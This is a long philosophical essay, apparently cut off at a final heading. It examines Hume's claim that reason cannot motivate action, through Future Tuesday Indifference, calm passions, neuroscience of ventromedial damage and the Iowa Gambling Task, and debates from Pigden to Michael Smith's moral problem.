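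Decision theory can find one fault in the man. Suppose his mild operation is due on Wednesday. On Monday he will pay a little to have the agonising operation on Tuesday instead, since he doesn't care about Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he cares again, and will pay to move back to Wednesday. He has paid twice to end up where he began. But this happens because his preferences change at midnight, and at any one moment they are as consistent as the preference about the finger. (Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that such an agent could still be highly intelligent, because by "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.)

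Sharon Street defended the indifferent man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of imagining him. In one, he begins to care each time Tuesday arrives, so he is almost two people in conflict. The one who plans on Monday arranges suffering for the one who wakes up on Tuesday and tries to escape it. Our unease may then be partly moral, because one seems to be mistreating the other.

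Street therefore imagines a man, Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. She suggests that some odd evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays he feels pain with detachment, as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals, and it doesn't upset him. She argues that when we picture him in detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he hardly suffers then. If we locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So he may simply prefer to have pain on the days when it bothers him least, which is sensible.

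To separate the two explanations, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. On Tuesday the machine would give him intense suffering, making him believe it was Wednesday if necessary to stop him from detaching himself from it. On Wednesday it would give him only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as it first appeared.

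Chappell shows that Indy was the wrong example, but his verdict on the right one, the man who picks the Tuesday session, depends on intuition. Street could reply that the man seems irrational only because nobody we know cares about the days of the week in this way. The man isn't mistaken about any truth, so anyone who already accepts Hume's definition of reason as only the discovery of truth and falsehood will conclude that his choice is not contrary to reason. But many people will feel surer that it is irrational to choose agony because of the name of a day than they are of Hume's definition, and the example gives them good reason to doubt that definition.

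## Calm passions mistaken for reason

Most people have wanted one thing while thinking another better, and have felt the two pull against each other. If reason cannot oppose a passion, as Hume argues, they must be wrong to think that reason was one side of the conflict. Hume explains the mistake at T 2.3.3.8–10. He accepts that there was a struggle but thinks both sides were passions, and that people mistake one of them for reason because they hardly feel it.

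### Why people confuse them

Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion. Someone who works out that the 8.15 train will miss its connection feels nothing in doing so. Hume makes an exception for the loftiest philosophy and for the hair-splitting of the schools. Some desires are just as calm. Hume says that they "produce little emotion in the mind", and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. People who classify mental activities by how they feel will therefore attribute both these desires and reasoning to reason.

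Hume finds two kinds of desire that are often calm. One kind consists of natural instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. A father who gets up at six to make his daughter's packed lunch may feel only sleepy, but on Hume's view he would still be in bed if he had no kindness towards her. The other is "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such". A woman who moves her savings to an account that pays more interest wants to be better off, without craving any particular thing.

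The instincts that produce calm passions can also produce violent ones. A father's kindness towards his daughter turns into terror if she runs into the road. Hume's own examples are the resentment he feels when someone injures him, which makes him want that person to suffer whether or not he gains by it, and the fear that rises when great harm is close. At the start of Book 2, Hume had classed whole types of passion as calm or violent, with the sense of beauty among the calm ones and love, grief and pride among the violent ones, though he admitted that the division was rough. By Part 3, he treats a single passion as calm at some times and violent at others.

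Hutcheson drew a similar distinction before Hume did, and *The Passions*, a chapter on Book 2, connects Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions with Hutcheson and the earlier moralist Shaftesbury. In his *Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*, published in one volume with the *Illustrations*, Hutcheson separates the calm desire for good, which follows reflection and may aim at one's own good or other people's, from particular passions such as hunger, ambition and anger, which arise on specific occasions. He preferred to keep the word "passion" for desires that come with a confused, violent feeling strong enough to crowd out deliberate thought. In the *Illustrations* he suggests that people oppose reason to affection because they notice that violent affections stop us from considering the consequences of what we do. He thought this was a good reason to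 distinguish passionate actions from those that come from calm desire, but not to conclude that any action comes from reason without desire.

Hume added to Hutcheson's account the claim that people confuse calm desire with reasoning because the two feel alike. He also dropped most of Hutcheson's ranking of motives, in which calm goodwill towards everyone was the best and should govern the rest. In these paragraphs, Hume is mostly describing how people's minds work.

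Hume's explanation seems to conflict with his remark in Book 1 that whatever is in the mind must appear to us exactly as it is (T 1.4.2.7). If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could mistake a desire for reasoning. Hume could say that we correctly feel the calm desire as faint and only misclassify it. But a passion that people barely feel has little of the force and liveliness that are supposed to make it an impression. In effect, he has started to identify passions by what they do rather than how they feel.

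Hume's explanation of how people mistake calm passions for reason removes an objection to his theory, but it gives no new reason to think that reason alone cannot motivate action. It is only as convincing as his earlier arguments. A rationalist can reply that Hume has mistaken the quiet influence of reason for a passion. Reid took roughly this line, calling "calm passion" a misuse of words.

### Calm is not weak

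In *Of the causes of the violent passions* (T 2.3.4), Hume distinguishes a passion's violence, which is how much it disturbs us, from its strength, which is how much it influences what we do. Without this distinction, calm passions would count as weak and could hardly ever defeat a craving. A driver stuck behind a tractor may be furious but do nothing except mutter, so his anger is violent but weak. A cashier who has been honest for thirty years may hand in a lost wallet without feeling anything, although her honesty influences her life more than any anger does.

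Hume thinks strong passions are often calm. Once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", it usually stops producing agitation, because habit and its own force have overcome whatever resisted it. People may therefore be least aware of the desires that most govern their lives.

How violent a passion is depends mostly on the situation of its object. A good that arouses only a calm desire when far off will arouse a violent one when near. Uncertainty also makes a passion more violent, and so does a half-hidden object, which the imagination works to complete. Opposition stirs up an emotion that the stronger passion absorbs, which is why Hume thinks that people desire what is forbidden, and that a sense of duty which fails to overcome a desire tends to inflame it. He adds that to push a man into some action, it is usually better to work on his violent passions than on "what is vulgarly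 call'd his reason". Inoue (2013), in *The causes of the calm and the violent passions in Hume's Treatise*, complains that commentators read the section on reason and passion but neglect this material, which she considers no less crucial to Hume's theory of the will.

Hume uses the distinction to explain strength of mind, a virtue that "implies the prevalence of the calm passions above the violent", though he says nobody has it so constantly as never to give in. He also uses it against two simpler theories. People often knowingly act against their interest, which counts against the theory that they always pursue the greatest good they can see. They also often resist a violent passion for the sake of a distant plan, contrary to Locke's view that their present uneasiness always decides what they do. Hume concludes that both kinds of passion influence us, and that which one wins depends on a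 person's character and mood.

### One temptation, two explanations

Suppose a friend at a party offers a cigarette to a woman who quit smoking three months ago. She wants it badly, but she thinks of her father, who died of emphysema, and says no. Afterward she feels that reason overcame her desire.

On Hume's account, her craving was violent because the cigarette was inches away and she had forbidden herself to have it. Her belief that smoking might give her emphysema aroused an aversion. This aversion was calm because the illness, if it came, would be decades off, but three months of refusing had made it habitual, and it was stronger than the craving. She noticed only a craving and some thoughts, so she credited the thoughts with her refusal.

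A rationalist would say that she saw she had better reason to refuse, and that seeing this moved her. On this view, if she also came to want to refuse, it was because of that judgment, and no earlier aversion was needed.

If she had taken the cigarette, Hume would say that the craving was stronger that evening, and the rationalist would say that she had failed to do what she knew was reasonable. Both can also explain why picturing the hospital ward in detail helps her. Hume would say that it makes the evil seem nearer and her aversion more violent, and the rationalist would say that it helps her keep her mind on a good reason.

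She cannot settle the question by remembering how it felt, because it would have felt the same on either account. Hume and the rationalist disagree about what would have happened if she had made the same judgement without caring at all about her health, her future or her family's feelings. Hume thinks nothing would then have held her back, while the rationalist thinks the judgement still could have.

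### Whether anything could refute the theory

A critic may object that calm passions make Hume's theory impossible to test. A man finds a stamped letter on the pavement and posts it. He says that he felt nothing and simply thought it was the right thing to do. A follower of Hume replies that he must have had a calm benevolence towards the sender. The follower could say something similar about any action, and if the only evidence for the desire is the action it is supposed to explain, the explanation is empty. Similarly, if the stronger passion is just the one a person acts on, then saying that a woman refused because her aversion was stronger only repeats that she refused.

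Hume's phrase about knowing calm passions by their effects suggests a reply, because a desire has more than one effect. If the former smoker really has a calm aversion to illness, she should feel relieved when a chest scan is clear, notice articles about lungs, and take some trouble over other risks to her health. Above all, her aversion should stop being calm when the danger comes close. Hume's rules about nearness and uncertainty tell us when to expect that. If the man with the letter never helped anyone else, and didn't care whether the letter arrived, then calm benevolence would be a bad explanation of why he posted it. (Neil Sinhababu, a present-day Humean, applies the same method to the feeling of obligation.)

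This answers the complaint better for particular desires than for the general claim that every action needs a desire. A Humean who gives up benevolence as the motive in the letter case can propose a desire to do one's duty, then a wish to be tidy, and so on. A rationalist can also accept all the effects. Someone who judges that her health matters will presumably be relieved by a clear scan, whether her judgement rests on a desire or produced one. The theories' predictions differ more clearly for people who can reason and judge normally but whose feelings are impaired, and neurologists have described patients who seem to be like this.

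### The patient known as E.V.R.

E.V.R. was responsible at home and at work until the age of 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), he then lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, saw his long marriage end, briefly took up with a disreputable partner and finally had to move in with his parents. People took him for a malingerer. Eslinger and Damásio (1985) found that his measured intelligence was superior and that the change in his behaviour had lasted for eight years.

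In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They described social problems and moral dilemmas to him, and his solutions were comparable to those of healthy people. He could think of possible responses and foresee their consequences. Damasio added in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that after producing plenty of options in one session, the patient said he still wouldn't know what to do.

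E.V.R. seems close to the person Hume's argument requires, who knows the relevant truths and isn't moved by them. His case counts against the view that perceiving what is fitting is enough to direct anyone's will. It is less of a problem for Korsgaard, who allows that illness can stop people from responding to reasons. His remark about not knowing what to do also suggests that he may never have reached a verdict, in which case he had no judgement to ignore.

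He also still had desires, since he started a business and a love affair. In Hume's terms, he seems to have lost his strength of mind, because distant goods no longer aroused calm passions strong enough to guide him.

Studies have also challenged both parts of the description of such patients as having lost feeling but kept their intellect. Schneider and Koenigs report a 2017 study in which patients with ventromedial damage produced fewer workable solutions than other people to problems such as an angry friend at a party or an unpayable restaurant bill, a kind of task E.V.R. had done well. One study found that such patients reported sharp falls in negative emotion, but another found normal responses when experimenters induced different moods, and more negative feeling than usual in everyday life. Two studies of regret also had conflicting results, possibly because the patients in one of them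 had damage that spread into a neighbouring area.

### The gambling task

E.V.R.'s troubles did not show up on standard tests, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, invented a game that might reveal them. Players receive $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They don't know how many cards they will draw, or how the decks differ:

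| Decks | Gain on each card | Penalties per 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | Gain $250 |

The experimenters compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all four decks, preferred A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general was not the cause. E.V.R. did no better when retested a month later, a day after that, and six months on, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

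Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then tried to find out what the patients lacked. They tested ten healthy people and six patients, stopping the game at intervals to ask what the players understood. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a rough sign of emotion. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them. The patients never developed this sweating response. Half of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

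Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily signals connected with emotion mark options as good or bad and so help us choose. This resembles Hume's view, and the patients who named the bad decks and still drew from them seem to be people whose knowledge does not influence their actions. The experimenters also concluded that unconscious feelings guide healthy people before knowledge does, but this conclusion has held up less well.

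Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on", were too vague to bring out what players knew. They assigned 40 students at random to two groups of 20. One group got the original questions, with much the same results as before. The other had to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and say which deck they would choose if they could use only one. At every stage, most of this group knew which decks had served them best so far, and nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious signals are not needed to explain how healthy people play.

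They also had another explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks look good at first, and one pays out nine times in a row before a loss of $1,250, so the patients may find it hard to drop a habit that has paid off. Fellows and Farah had shuffled the cards so that the bad decks lost their early advantage, and patients with the same kind of damage played about as well as healthy people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory had never depended on the signals being unconscious. It holds that people need emotional signals to turn knowledge into good choices, and they thought that giving up a habit requires such a signal too. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, the patients who knew about the bad decks didn't sweat. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region has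 separate routes to the brain areas that control sweating and those that select actions, so one lesion might disrupt both even if neither depends on the other.

The gambling defect is well established, but its bearing on Hume is harder to judge. Schneider and Koenigs cite later replications and a study of 344 people with brain damage that linked poor play most strongly to the ventromedial area. If Maia and McClelland are right that healthy players sweat because they know which decks are bad, Hume can accept this, since he thinks that expecting pain arouses an aversion. The results with the shuffled decks don't count for or against him, because the patients who played them well presumably wanted to win. No group in these experiments lacked desires altogether, so the results can't show whether a judgement could move someone who had none.

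Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, while healthy people switched. If the patients no longer wanted the food, they seem to have chosen it out of habit, without a desire. That would be an exception to Hume's claim that every action needs a passion, but it would not support the view that reason motivates action.

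Weaker emotion can also improve decisions. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005), in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*, had people make 20 rounds of investment decisions. In each round they could keep a dollar or stake it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing, an average return of $1.25. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion made more advantageous decisions than healthy people, who staked the dollar less often. The results fit both the traditional rationalist view that passion disturbs reason and a Humean reading, on which the patients' calm desire for gain met less opposition from a violent fear of loss.

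### Moral judgement without motivation

Adina Roskies used the same patients to attack motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. That motive may be outweighed by another, such as self-interest, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* explains. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) argues that internalists face a dilemma. If they weaken the thesis, for example by limiting it to fully rational people, it is too weak to be interesting. If they keep it strong, it is false, because patients with ventromedial damage, whom she describes as walking counterexamples, have normal moral beliefs and no inclination to act on them.

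She must show that the patients lack the motive, not merely that other motives outweigh it. Their bad behaviour cannot show this, since people with ordinary motives also behave badly. Their weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures are better evidence, but skin conductance measures arousal. If Hume is right about calm passions, a person may have a strong desire that causes no measurable arousal.

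Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine doubted that the patients were making moral judgements of the kind internalists have in mind. Roskies (2006) reports two standard objections, that such people lack moral concepts and that they use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning by "wrong" what other people call wrong. The first seems unlikely for someone like E.V.R., who had presumably learned what "wrong" meant long before his operation. The second is possible, but internalists need independent evidence for it. If they assume that anyone who isn't moved must be using moral words in this sense, they protect their thesis from refutation, just as a Humean does by inventing a calm passion for every action.

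Kennett and Fine made a better point by distinguishing between solving an imaginary dilemma in a clinic and thinking "I ought to do this" at the moment of action. E.V.R. could solve the dilemmas but may never have reached that thought.

If Roskies is right, her patients support Hume against a rationalist such as Burnet, though not against Korsgaard. Hume would have to describe the patients differently, because he thinks moral approval is a feeling that influences conduct. He would probably say that they remember which acts they used to disapprove of but no longer feel the disapproval, which is close to the inverted-commas reply. Deciding between these descriptions would require asking patients what they think they ought to do just as they face a moral choice, and a card game offers no such choice.

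## Hume's argument that morality does not come from reason

At the start of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume uses his account of motivation to argue against the moral rationalists. Scholars call this argument the influence argument or the motivation argument.

### The argument in three lines

The argument (T 3.1.1.5–7) runs:

1. Morals influence people's passions and actions.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
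3. So morals do not come from reason.

Hume supports the first premise by pointing out that nobody would bother to teach morality if it had no effect on conduct, and that people are "often govern'd by their duties". Because he claims only that this happens often, his premise allows for exceptions. If a man thinks he ought to visit his aunt in hospital but goes to the pub instead, Hume can say that the man's opinion had too little influence that evening, or none.

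Hume takes the second premise from Book 2. He thinks anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, because "An active principle can never be founded on an inactive". He says reason remains inactive whether it studies physical objects or people's conduct.

### Whether the conclusion follows

By "morals" Hume could mean moral facts or people's opinions about them. Pigden, introducing the essay collection *Hume on Motivation and Virtue* (2009), argues that he means opinions, since Hume's evidence is that "the opinion of injustice" deters people. The wrongness of a theft doesn't deter people who don't notice it. So the argument is about how people come to hold moral opinions.

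But Hume also draws a conclusion about the facts, that an act's goodness does not consist in its being reasonable, and this takes a further step. People usually tell that milk has gone off by their disgust at the smell, but a chemist could find this out with a test. Similarly, even if moral opinions normally come from feeling, reason might be able to reach them too. Hume has to show that it never could, and his principle about active and inactive things is supposed to do this.

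The principle is false as a general rule, since a match factory cannot light a stove but makes matches that can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds the inference doubtful and notes that Hume doesn't defend it.

Hume could repair the principle by reading "alone" strictly, so that matches don't light a stove alone because someone has to strike them. If reasoning alone produced a moral judgement, and that judgement alone produced an action, then reasoning alone would have produced the action, which Hume denies can happen. This inference is valid, but it needs stronger versions of both premises.

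The premise about reason must now mean that reasoning never starts an action, even through a series of effects. Hume's own account of belief counts against this, as the dental patient's dread of toothache showed. Hume could make the weaker claim that an action is never the conclusion of reasoning, but then reasoning might still produce a moral judgement, which might move someone. Rachel Cohon avoids the principle by taking Hume to compare two activities, reasoning and telling right from wrong. Only telling right from wrong produces passions directly, so the two cannot be the same activity. A rationalist will reply that telling right from wrong also ends in a judgement, and that any passion comes afterwards.

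The premise about morals must mean that moral judgements move people without help from any desire they already have. Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, points out that Hume's evidence doesn't show this. People put up signs saying "Danger: High Voltage!" because the signs affect conduct, but they do so only because people want to stay alive. Moral opinions may work in the same way, because most people want to do what is right. Parents tell children which acts are wrong and also teach them to want to avoid those acts. Pigden thinks that three of Hume's four statements of the argument in this section are invalid because they overlook the possibility that moral judgements depend on such a desire.

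Pigden also objects that the argument begs the question, at least when philosophers use it to show that moral opinions are not beliefs. Hume's case that reason is inert begins with the claim that reason discovers only relations between ideas and matters of fact. If moral beliefs fit neither category, he has excluded them without argument, and if they fit one, he has to show that they are inert too. So Hume needs separate grounds for thinking that reason doesn't discover moral truths, and he offers several later in the section.

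### Fruit, windows and trees

Hume argues that a false judgement doesn't make the resulting act wrong. Someone who misjudges how a fruit will taste, or how to get it, is unlucky, not wicked. If falsehood made acts wrong, an error about an apple would be as bad as an error about a kingdom, and all vices would be equal, since falsehood doesn't come in degrees. A mistake about right and wrong can't be what makes an act wrong either, because a thief who thinks that theft is permissible is mistaken only if theft is already wrong for some other reason. These arguments count against anyone who says that wrongness consists in error, but a follower of Samuel Clarke could accept them, because Clarke held that fitness and unfitness exist before anyone judges them.

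Hume next considers the view, which he attributes to William Wollaston, that an act is wrong because it causes false judgements. He imagines a passer-by who sees him through a window with his neighbour's wife and mistakes her for Hume's wife. If that mistake made the adultery wrong, Hume could have made it innocent by shutting the window. A burglar who climbed in quietly by a ladder would also be innocent, since anyone who saw him would know he was a burglar. People with a squint would be guilty, because they mislead others about whom they are greeting.

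In these jokes, Hume misses Wollaston's view that the act itself makes the false declaration, whether or not anyone sees it, so shutting the window would change nothing. Hume has two better objections. First, taking someone's goods can declare that they belong to the taker only if property exists, and property already involves right and wrong. Second, Wollaston must explain why it is wrong to declare a falsehood. In passages that Mattey quotes, Wollaston says that doing so defies God, who made things as they are, but then he has to explain what is wrong with defying God.

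Clarke compared moral truths with mathematical ones. In reply, Hume asks which relation reason perceives in a wrong act. He says that people can demonstrate only four kinds of relation: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four hold between lifeless things as well as between people.

Hume's example is the murder of a parent. An oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that overtops the oak and kills it. The oak caused the sapling to exist and the sapling destroyed the oak, and the same relations hold between a parent and a child who murders them. If the wrongness of the murder lay in these relations, the sapling would also have done wrong. Hume expects the reply that the sapling didn't choose to kill. He answers that a choice is only the cause of the killing, and that the relations are the same with or without it.

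Hume's comparison of a person who murders a parent with a sapling that kills its parent tree overlooks some relations. The murderer may know that the victim is a parent, remember years of kindness and still intend the death. These are relations between a mind and another person, and the sapling has none of them. Hume says that a moral relation would have to hold only between mental acts and external objects, and he finds such a relation hard to imagine. Responding to remembered kindness with deliberate harm seems to be one. But Clarke would still have to show that reason perceives the wrongness in that relation, since someone might fully understand the description and see nothing to object to.

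Hume thinks incest is a closer comparison, because animals mate with their relatives and nobody blames them. A rationalist may say that animals can't reason well enough to see that it is wrong. Hume objects that the wrongness must exist before reason can see it, so the rationalist's view would make animals guilty without knowing it. He calls this argument "entirely decisive", but a rationalist can answer it. A parrot that squawks "I promise" and does nothing has not broken a promise, because only creatures that understand promises can make them. It doesn't follow that people create the wrongness of promise-breaking by noticing it. Other duties may also bind only creatures that can understand them.

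### Knowing virtue and conforming the will to it

Hume thinks that even if Clarke could name the relation that makes an act wrong, Clarke would still face a harder task, because knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it (T 3.1.1.22–23). To prove that right and wrong are laws for every rational mind, the rationalists must also show that this relation is necessarily connected to the will, so that the connection holds in every well-disposed mind, however greatly those minds differ in other ways.

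Hume argues that nobody can show this:

1. If perceiving a moral relation moves someone, the perception causes a change in that person's will.
2. People learn what causes what only from experience, and should not extend such knowledge beyond it.
3. Nobody has experience of every kind of rational mind.
4. So nobody can know that perceiving a moral relation would move every rational mind.

For example, suppose that everyone who has ever recognized that cruelty is wrong has felt some reluctance to be cruel. This would be excellent evidence about human beings, but very little evidence about a creature with a quite different nature that could follow the same proof. Balguy thought that people without natural compassion might still help someone in distress "merely from the reason of the thing". On Hume's view, Balguy could find out whether this was true only by observing such people.

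The argument doesn't depend on the claim that reason is inert, which Hume mentions here only as an additional point. Someone who rejects that claim and thinks moral beliefs move human beings still has to explain why those beliefs would be sure to move every other rational being. By the same argument, though, Hume cannot rule out by thought alone that moral truths move every rational mind.

A rationalist might answer that a law can bind people even if it doesn't motivate them, as a speed limit applies to drivers who don't care about it. On this view, cruelty would be wrong even for an indifferent creature, and Hume was mistaken to think that an obligation must have some influence on the will. This is a good answer, but a rationalist who gives it must give up the claim Hume was attacking, that perceiving what is right is enough to direct any rational will.

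Others might try to make the connection true by definition. If a moral truth is defined as one that motivates every rational mind that grasps it, we can know without experience that moral truths motivate rational minds, but we still have to find out whether any moral truths exist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted roughly this definition in 1977, but he agreed with Hume that no truth has such power and concluded that there are no moral facts.

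One could instead define "rational" to cover only those moved by moral truths. Pigden imagines a talking mantis from Mars who likes to eat human brains and has no interest in the welfare of anyone but mantises. By this definition she isn't rational, however clever she is. Pigden objects that this makes the rationalists' claim trivial. They thought that morality binds all creatures who can think and act, whereas the definition limits it to creatures who already share our concerns.

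*Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) discusses a third possible definition, on which people call a judgement moral only if some motivation goes with it. Similarly, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp could cause an identical burn. On this definition, if two creatures had the same belief about cruelty and only one was moved by it, only that one would count as having made a moral judgement. Hume could still ask why the belief moved one and not the other.

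A rationalist who wants to offer more than a definition needs to explain what rationality is without mentioning morality, and then argue that anyone rational in that sense will do what they judge right.

### Michael Smith's puzzle

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith tried to supply both in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which begins with a modern relative of Hume's argument. Smith finds three claims plausible:

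- Moral judgements express beliefs about objective matters of fact.
- Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
- Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about means, and beliefs and desires are distinct states.

The claims seem inconsistent. If a woman's judgement that she ought to return a borrowed book is a belief, and beliefs are distinct from desires, then she should be able to make the judgement without any desire to return the book. But according to the claim about motivation, the desire comes with the judgement. One way to resolve the apparent inconsistency is to reject one of the three claims.

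Pigden rejects the claim that moral judgements bring motivation with them. He thinks people usually do what they judge right because they want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. This fits the patients with frontal brain damage who seem to make normal moral judgements but are not moved by them, if that description of them is correct. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends and families. He says a husband who saves his wife because husbands ought to do so has "one thought too many", and he calls a desire to do right as such a moral fetish. Pigden replies with two imaginary appeals from Amnesty International. He gladly writes a letter for an imprisoned philosopher whose views he shares. The next night he is asked to write for a member of a sect whose views he detests, and he does so only because he thinks he ought to. The reply is convincing, because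 someone can care directly about many people and still need a general wish to do right in order to help those they don't care about.

Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, rejects the belief-desire theory and argues that every belief can move people without a separate desire. In one example, a researcher, Margot, supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. She shakes her head when a colleague asks if she knew this, and later says she hadn't realised that any marine turtles were dying out. Bromwich finds it hard to make sense of Margot having this belief, and concludes that believing something involves being disposed to act as if it were true.

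This doesn't show that the belief settles what a person will do. Someone who believes that a stove is hot may keep away from it or put a kettle on it, depending on what they want. A blackmailer who believes that adultery is wrong may act on the belief by threatening to expose an adulterer. Bromwich is more persuasive in answering Smith's claim that depression can remove people's motivation while leaving their moral judgement intact. Smith gives no evidence for this, and Bromwich cites studies showing that depression also distorts thinking.

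Non-cognitivists reject the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. In *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, Eggers quotes Russ Shafer-Landau's version of their argument, that moral judgements necessarily motivate, beliefs alone do not, and so moral judgements are not beliefs. On the simplest non-cognitivist view, emotivism, someone who says "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, much as a groan expresses pain. Saying "I disapprove of stealing" is different, because it reports a feeling and may be false. Emotivism easily explains why moral judgements move people, but it has trouble explaining how people reason about morality. Someone who sees nothing wrong with stealing can accept that if stealing is wrong, then helping a thief is wrong, and this sentence doesn't express disapproval of anything.

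Smith's own solution keeps all three claims. In outline, it runs:

1. If it is right to do something, there is a reason to do it.
2. People have a reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. This means having no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires.
3. All fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances, so there are objective facts about what is right.
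4. If a woman believes that she would want herself to return the book if she were fully rational, but doesn't want to return it, her attitudes don't fit together. So if she is rational, she will want to.

The belief and the desire are still distinct, because depression or weakness of will can stop her from having the desire. The connection also doesn't rely on a definition like the one that excluded the mantis, since Smith explains rationality in terms of coherence.

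The claim that all rational people would want the same thing is the hardest step to believe. A person who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger can have consistent preferences. Even with full information, coherence alone doesn't seem to give such a person any reason to change those preferences. If fully rational people would not want the same thing, then on Smith's analysis there are no objective facts about what is right.

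Strandberg doubts the last step. A belief can conflict with another belief, but it is less clear how it can conflict with a desire. The step also requires people to want what they *believe* they would want if their desires were coherent, and this belief may be false. Suppose a man wrongly thinks that his fully rational self would want him to give away all his money. If he comes to want this, his desires will fit his belief but be further from what a fully rational person would want.

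Frank Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, uses an example about three drugs to object to the role of full rationality. A doctor knows that one drug will partly relieve a patient. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and one would kill, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor ought to prescribe the partial remedy. But a fully rational adviser in Smith's sense would know which drug was the cure and would want the doctor to prescribe it.

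In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith now says that his book *The Moral Problem* gave the wrong answer to the question of how reason could criticise what people want for its own sake. He looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* (2025) suggests that the puzzle may have no answer. Suppose someone sincerely defends a moral claim but feels no pull to act on it. If believing something means having enough of certain dispositions, and "believe" is vague, there may be no fact about whether that person believes the claim.

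### Whether Hume thought moral judgements are beliefs

Many twentieth-century philosophers took Hume to be a non-cognitivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four readings of what he thought people do when they call an act such as theft vicious:

| Reading | What someone does by calling theft vicious | True or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-propositional | Expresses disapproval | Neither |
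| Subjective description | Describes what an observer feels, or would feel from an unbiased point of view | Either |
| Dispositional | Says that theft tends to cause disapproval in suitable observers | Either |
| Moral sensing (Cohon's reading) | Attributes to theft the quality that people experience when they feel disapproval | Either |

The main support for the non-propositional reading, the only one that makes Hume a non-cognitivist, is the influence argument. If reason forms all our beliefs, and moral judgements don't come from reason, then moral judgements aren't beliefs. But Hume thinks people get some beliefs directly from their senses, without reasoning, as when someone sees a red book on the table. So moral judgements could be beliefs that come from feeling. *Hume's sentimentalism* also calls the influence argument a poor basis for the non-cognitivist reading.

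Hume's discussion of murder supports the other readings. He says that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and you will not find the vice until you look into your own breast and notice your disapproval (T 3.1.1.26). He says that when you call the murder vicious, you mean that your nature gives you a feeling of blame when you think about it. This is a claim about yourself that can be true or false. He also compares vice and virtue with sounds and colours, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind. Golub remarks of such views, in *Reid on Moral Sentimentalism*, that someone who thinks colours are only sensations will naturally still count judgements about colour as beliefs. In the second *Enquiry*, Hume defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and calls it a plain matter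 of fact which actions do so.

In the section's last paragraph, which non-cognitivists often cite, Hume complains that writers on morals move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be without explaining the change. Pigden reads this as a point about logic. According to the logicians of Hume's day, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain anything missing from its premises. By that rule nobody can deduce anything about teapots from premises that don't mention them, but statements about teapots are still true or false.

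The evidence favours the view that Hume thought moral judgements can be true, but this makes his influence argument harder to defend. If calling theft vicious means that it would arouse disapproval in human observers, reasoning could show that theft is vicious. Pigden, summarising an essay by Norva Lo, mentions a Martian anthropologist who learns by study how the human moral sense works. The Martian could know which acts are vicious without disapproving of any of them. So on this reading the feeling of disapproval is what moves people, and someone can believe that an act is vicious without having that feeling.

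## The sensible knave

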